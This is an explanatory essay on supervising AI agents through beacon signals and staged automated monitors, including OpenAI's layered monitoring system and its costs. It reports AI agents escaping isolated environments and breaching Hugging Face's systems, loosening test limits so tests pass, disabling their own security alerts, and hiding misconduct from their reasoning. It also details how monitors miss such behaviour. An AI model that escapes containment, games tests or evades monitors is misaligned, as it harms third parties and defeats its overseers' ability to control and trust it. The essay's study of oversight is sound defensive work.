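A tone chosen from four conveys at most two bits and serves as the first layer of detail. If the tone indicated that contact was needed, the spacecraft would send a summary through a large antenna, starting with the main events since the last contact and continuing with detailed measurements from around each problem.

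DeCoste and colleagues treat the tone as an instruction to the ground about how soon to make contact. They warn against thinking of it as a small amount of telemetry, because it is then easy to argue for a little more. The same warning applies to the developer's screen, where each extra detail seems to need little attention but 300 of them together need a lot.

An agent that reports only trouble is silent both when it is working well and when it has crashed. A regular signal that all is well, such as the "nominal" tone, lets the supervisor tell the two apart. Looking at five status lights for two seconds every minute would take the developer two minutes an hour, compared with 50 for reading every report.

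The tests ran from January to September 1999. An antenna at Goldstone in California received the tones. On three occasions in April, the software on the spacecraft chose the tone itself. The engineer on the ground did not know which tone to expect but identified it correctly each time.

Deciding when to raise an alarm was harder than sending one. In February, several measurements immediately crossed their limits because the team had entered many limits in the wrong units. The next month, the team found a fault that turned high sensor readings into negative numbers. Later alarms came from real but harmless changes, such as the spacecraft cooling as it moved away from the Sun. Turning to photograph objects for navigation also moved temperatures and power readings outside their usual range, so the team applied different limits during these turns.

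The experiment showed that the method worked technically, but it gave little evidence about supervision. The team did not rely on the tones during the main phase of the mission, so it could not calculate what they saved. Software to send the "urgent" tone after a serious fault was on board, but the team never switched it on. For the extended mission, the team planned to replace a four-hour weekly status check with a tone lasting about 30 minutes. With the other eight-hour contact unchanged, this would have cut antenna time from 12 hours a week to 8.5, as long as no tone signalled that more contact was needed.

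In the payment test, the weak point would be the choice of tone. The third agent finished its task and the test passed, so an agent judging its own work would probably send "nominal". The developer could instead set a threshold in advance, as the spacecraft's engineers did, so that any change to a test's time limit triggered the "interesting" tone. Some of those changes would be harmless, and the developer would have to keep adjusting the threshold to avoid being called too often.

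## Automated monitors that read in the supervisor's place

A rule that alerts the developer whenever an agent changes a test's time limit is a small automated monitor. It checks every edit, and the developer sees only the ones that match. A language model can monitor far more broadly. The agents still produce all their detailed output, but the model reads it and the developer receives only alerts. This frees the 50 minutes an hour that the developer spent reading, but the model needs computing power, and the developer may never hear about a mistake the model misses.

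### What a staged monitor costs

A capable model that investigated every action thoroughly could use more computing power than the agents themselves. Designers therefore divide the work into stages. A cheap detector checks everything, and a costlier investigator examines only what the detector flags. The extra computing power, as a share of what the agents use, is

overhead = c1 + f × c2

Here c1 is the computing power used to run the detector on everything, as a share of the computing power used for the work itself, f is the share of the work it flags, and c2 is the computing power used to investigate a flagged item, as a multiple of the computing power used to produce it. If c1 is 1%, f is 1% and c2 is 5, the overhead is 1% + 1% × 5 = 6%. Investigating everything would take 500%.

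If the five agents use $10 of computing power an hour, the monitor costs 60 cents an hour, slightly more than the agents' narration and about a hundredth of what the developer's reading cost.

The detector can run with little computation because it doesn't have to process text. As a language model generates each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small formula that turns these numbers, which the model has already computed, into a score for something like deception. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) describes two systems, from papers by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that both run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Those systems look for people misusing a model, whereas the developer wants to know when the agent itself does something wrong.

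### False alarms and missed cases

If the agents run day and night, they take 7,200 actions a day. At the earlier rate of one in 3,000, they loosen a test 2.4 times a day. Suppose the detector flags 90% of the loosened tests and 1% of everything else, and the investigator passes on 80% of the loosened tests it sees and 2% of the false alarms.

| One day | All actions | Flagged by the detector | Passed on by the investigator |
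|---|---|---|---|
| Loosened tests | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Other actions | 7,198 | 72 | 1.4 |
| Share that are loosened tests | 0.03% | 3% | 55% |
| Developer's time, at two minutes each | 240 hours | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes |

The detector wrongly flags only one ordinary action in a hundred, but 97% of its alerts are false because ordinary actions are far more common than loosened tests. The investigator reduces the false alarms from 72 to one or two a day.

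It also misses some real cases. A loosened test reaches the developer only if both stages flag it, so the combined catch rate is 90% × 80% = 72%. Four stages that each caught 90% would together catch 66%. The developer is the last stage, and if they dismiss one real alert in five, the 72% falls to 58%.

The second stage is still worth having here. It misses an extra 0.43 loosened tests a day, which cost $86 at $200 each, but it saves the developer from checking 71 alerts, which would have cost $142. It would stop being worthwhile if a missed test cost more than about $330. But the comparison assumes that the developer would check all 74 of the detector's alerts with equal care, which approval fatigue makes unlikely.

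Later stages can remove false alarms but can't recover a case the detector never flagged, so designers tend to make the detector over-sensitive. This uses more computing power. Suppose a more sensitive setting catches 99% of loosened tests but flags 5% of everything else. The overhead rises from 6% to 26%, which adds $48 a day, and about six more false alarms add another $12. The whole chain now catches 79% of loosened tests instead of 72%, which saves about $35 a day if each mistake costs $200. The developer should therefore keep the less sensitive setting when a mistake costs $200, but use the more sensitive one when it costs $2,000.

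### OpenAI's system and its 20% overhead

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors on those evaluations. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described an expanded monitoring system and gave a public estimate of its cost.

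In OpenAI's monitoring system, activation classifiers check every token a model generates and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the run stops at that point, but OpenAI describes the pause as a step its staff would take.

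OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. The August rules required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, so the 20% applies only to that work. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference, the same rate would add 5% to its total inference compute. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has not disclosed what share it monitors, and a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

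The figure is OpenAI's own estimate, and the company says the overhead varies substantially between workloads. The figure leaves out the time of the people who answer the alerts, and the post doesn't show how much comes from the detector and how much from the investigators. With the example's values for c1 and c2, an overhead of 20% would mean the detector flagged 3.8% of the work. A reviewer that read everything would add the same overhead if each review took a fifth of the computing power used to produce the text. That is possible, because a model reads faster than it writes and the reviewer can be a smaller model.

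By late October, the system had four layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The table follows the account in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*:

| Layer | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's internal activity | Monitored traffic, except the two kinds that go straight to layer 1 |
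| 1: model-based reviewer | Recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Whatever the probes flag, a random 5% of the rest, and all traffic from frontier reinforcement learning and from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's history across the task; it can also run code in isolation | Whatever the reviewer flags |
| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, system measurements and earlier incidents | Flagged cases from sensitive workloads |

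Adding the random 5% to the developer's two-stage monitor would raise f from 1% to about 6% and the overhead from 6% to 31%. The detector misses only 0.24 loosened tests a day, so the sample would include a missed one about every 83 days. The sample is more useful for measuring what the detector misses, and a company with thousands of times the traffic would soon have enough cases to do so. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI samples for a similar reason, because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

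False alarms affect OpenAI's system as they do the developer's. Diario TI reports that the company can't keep urgent alerts on around the clock for all workloads because of them. Only alerts about frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts for most other traffic reach people during office hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are off.

OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than monitors built on two other models in the series, although it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company's October post gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't calculate how much detection the 20% provides.

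Incomplete coverage also limits the result. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitor, from March 2026, left less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, later tested the version in use until 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring might have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. If the developer's monitor did not review a tenth of the traffic and nobody noticed, it would catch 65% of loosened tests instead of 72%.

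The 20% estimate predates the October changes, and neither NDTV Profit nor Diario TI gives a newer one. OpenAI has also widened the system since then. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that monitoring covers most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

Other developers have published less about cost. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes de IA* (2026) compares the three companies but gives no computing cost for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch, and it checks only a 0.2% sample of some traffic. With the example's c2, such a sample would give the developer a 1% overhead. The sample would include a loosened test about once every seven months.

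Google DeepMind used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by coding agents. Most of what it flagged came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. The agent that loosened the payment test was not attacking anything either. A security team might regard such cases as false alarms, but the developer would want to see many of them.

### The delay between an action and an alert

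Each of the developer's agents acts once a minute. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and the developer takes another 30 to assess it, the agent has taken 60 more actions by then.

The monitor could instead approve each action before it happens. If a check took ten seconds, each agent would spend ten minutes of every hour waiting. If the software could recognise irreversible actions, the monitor could approve only those in advance and check the rest afterwards. The five agents together take two or three irreversible actions an hour, so the total delay would be at most half a minute per hour.

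An alert within half an hour is fast enough for some incidents. OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident through its newer monitors. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did this reconstruction itself, after it knew what had happened, and Diario TI found no published independent validation.

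A live case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way to reach the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is still a single case, and because the monitors caught it, it doesn't show how often they miss such behavior.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service OpenAI introduced in November that can stop research jobs. Every research job needs the service's authorisation before it can generate more output. A job can continue for at most 35 seconds after an order to stop, because the software briefly stores earlier authorisations. If Control Room fails, no job gets permission to continue.

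These short delays depend on someone being available. If the alert comes at 6 p.m. and the developer reads it at 9 the next morning, the agent will have taken 900 more actions. An automatic pause would prevent that. OpenAI already pauses some workloads automatically, and according to Diario TI it is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

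False alarms do more harm when they pause agents automatically. With the detector alone, the 72 false alarms a day would stop each agent after less than two hours on average, so little work would get done overnight. With the investigator added, there would be about one false alarm in those 15 hours, so the developer might find one of the five agents idle in the morning.

### Mistakes the monitor shares with the agent

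A monitor built on a similar language model may accept the same bad argument. If it finds the third agent's explanation for the longer time limit reasonable, it will approve the edit, much as all three judges in the study by Li and colleagues failed to catch a false claim.

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches bad edits the first one misses. Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of bad edits, and the developer gets an alert if either flags one. If their misses are independent, both miss 4% of bad edits. If half of each monitor's misses are edits that neither can recognise, both miss about 11%. The second monitor may also nearly double the number of false alarms. Chaining monitors in stages, so that the developer gets an alert only if every stage flags the edit, has the opposite effect, with fewer false alarms but more missed bad edits.

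In a discussion of *OpenAI: How we monitor internal coding agents* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter from inside the company says that OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. The commenter favours relying mainly on the most powerful models.

Giving monitors different evidence may help more than running them on different models. The rule that compares the old and new time limits flags a change from 5 to 30 seconds however the agent explains it. Layer 3 of OpenAI's system checks the agent's account against network logs that the agent did not write. *Monitoring monitorability* notes that doubts about faithfulness apply to any partial view of an agent, including its activations, not just to its written reasoning.

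Monitors in OpenAI's evaluations usually did better when they could read the agent's reasoning, but reading it can also make them worse. According to Diario TI, METR found that in an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it could not, perhaps because the reasoning offered justifications for the actions. This was one incident, so it doesn't overturn the broader result, but it suggests running one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigating when they disagree.

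Monitors can also lose their value over time. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning instead of avoiding it. OpenAI has observed this, so when a monitor flags an example during training, the company keeps the example and leaves the reward unchanged. This gives up a chance to correct the behaviour directly, but it preserves the evidence and lets training continue while the flagged example is investigated.

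The reasoning may become less informative anyway. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warns that if future models lose as much monitorability as Astra did, it would soon be significantly less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. A higher overhead wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a more thorough investigator can't find evidence that the model never wrote down. It would need other evidence, such as activations or records of what the agent did.

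### What a supervisor loses by seeing only alerts

A developer who sees three alerts a day knows little about the other 7,197 actions. When an alert arrives, they may not remember what the agent was working on or what behaviour is normal in that part of the code. The automation experiments described earlier give some reason for concern, though they did not vary how much the supervisor read.

Reading everything is a poor remedy because it costs the developer $50 an hour, while loosened tests would cause only $20 of damage an hour if nobody caught them. The monitor in the example costs about 86 cents an hour, including the time to check its alerts, and lets through $5.60 of damage. At OpenAI's 20%, it would cost $2.26. These totals use invented catch rates and cover only one kind of mistake. By reading everything, the developer might also find other problems, such as an agent that had misunderstood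 the whole task.

The developer could keep some of that knowledge more cheaply by reading a few ordinary tasks in full. Ten minutes of this each working day would cost $10. They would learn what normal work looks like and could compare alerts with it. They might also discover a kind of mistake that the monitor doesn't check for.

The alert can supply some of the missing context. If it says only "Agent 3 loosened a test instead of changing the code under test", the developer learns what happened but has nothing to judge it by. The alert should also include the task, the old and new limits, and a link to the steps before and after the edit. An investigator's summary is itself an explanation and could be wrong, so the developer needs the trace to check it. The software must therefore keep the trace for at least as long as an alert might take to arrive.

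The developer also needs a regular sign that the monitor is still working, like the "nominal" tone from Deep Space 1. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled its security alerts. A daily test edit that should always trigger an alert would reveal such a failure within a day. The test would take two minutes of the developer's time, worth $2.

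For companies that use OpenAI's most capable models, the alert may go to someone like the developer. NDTV Profit reports that external monitoring doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user information to review, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. A customer who does this spends time answering the alerts, including the false ones, and OpenAI's 20% doesn't include that time.
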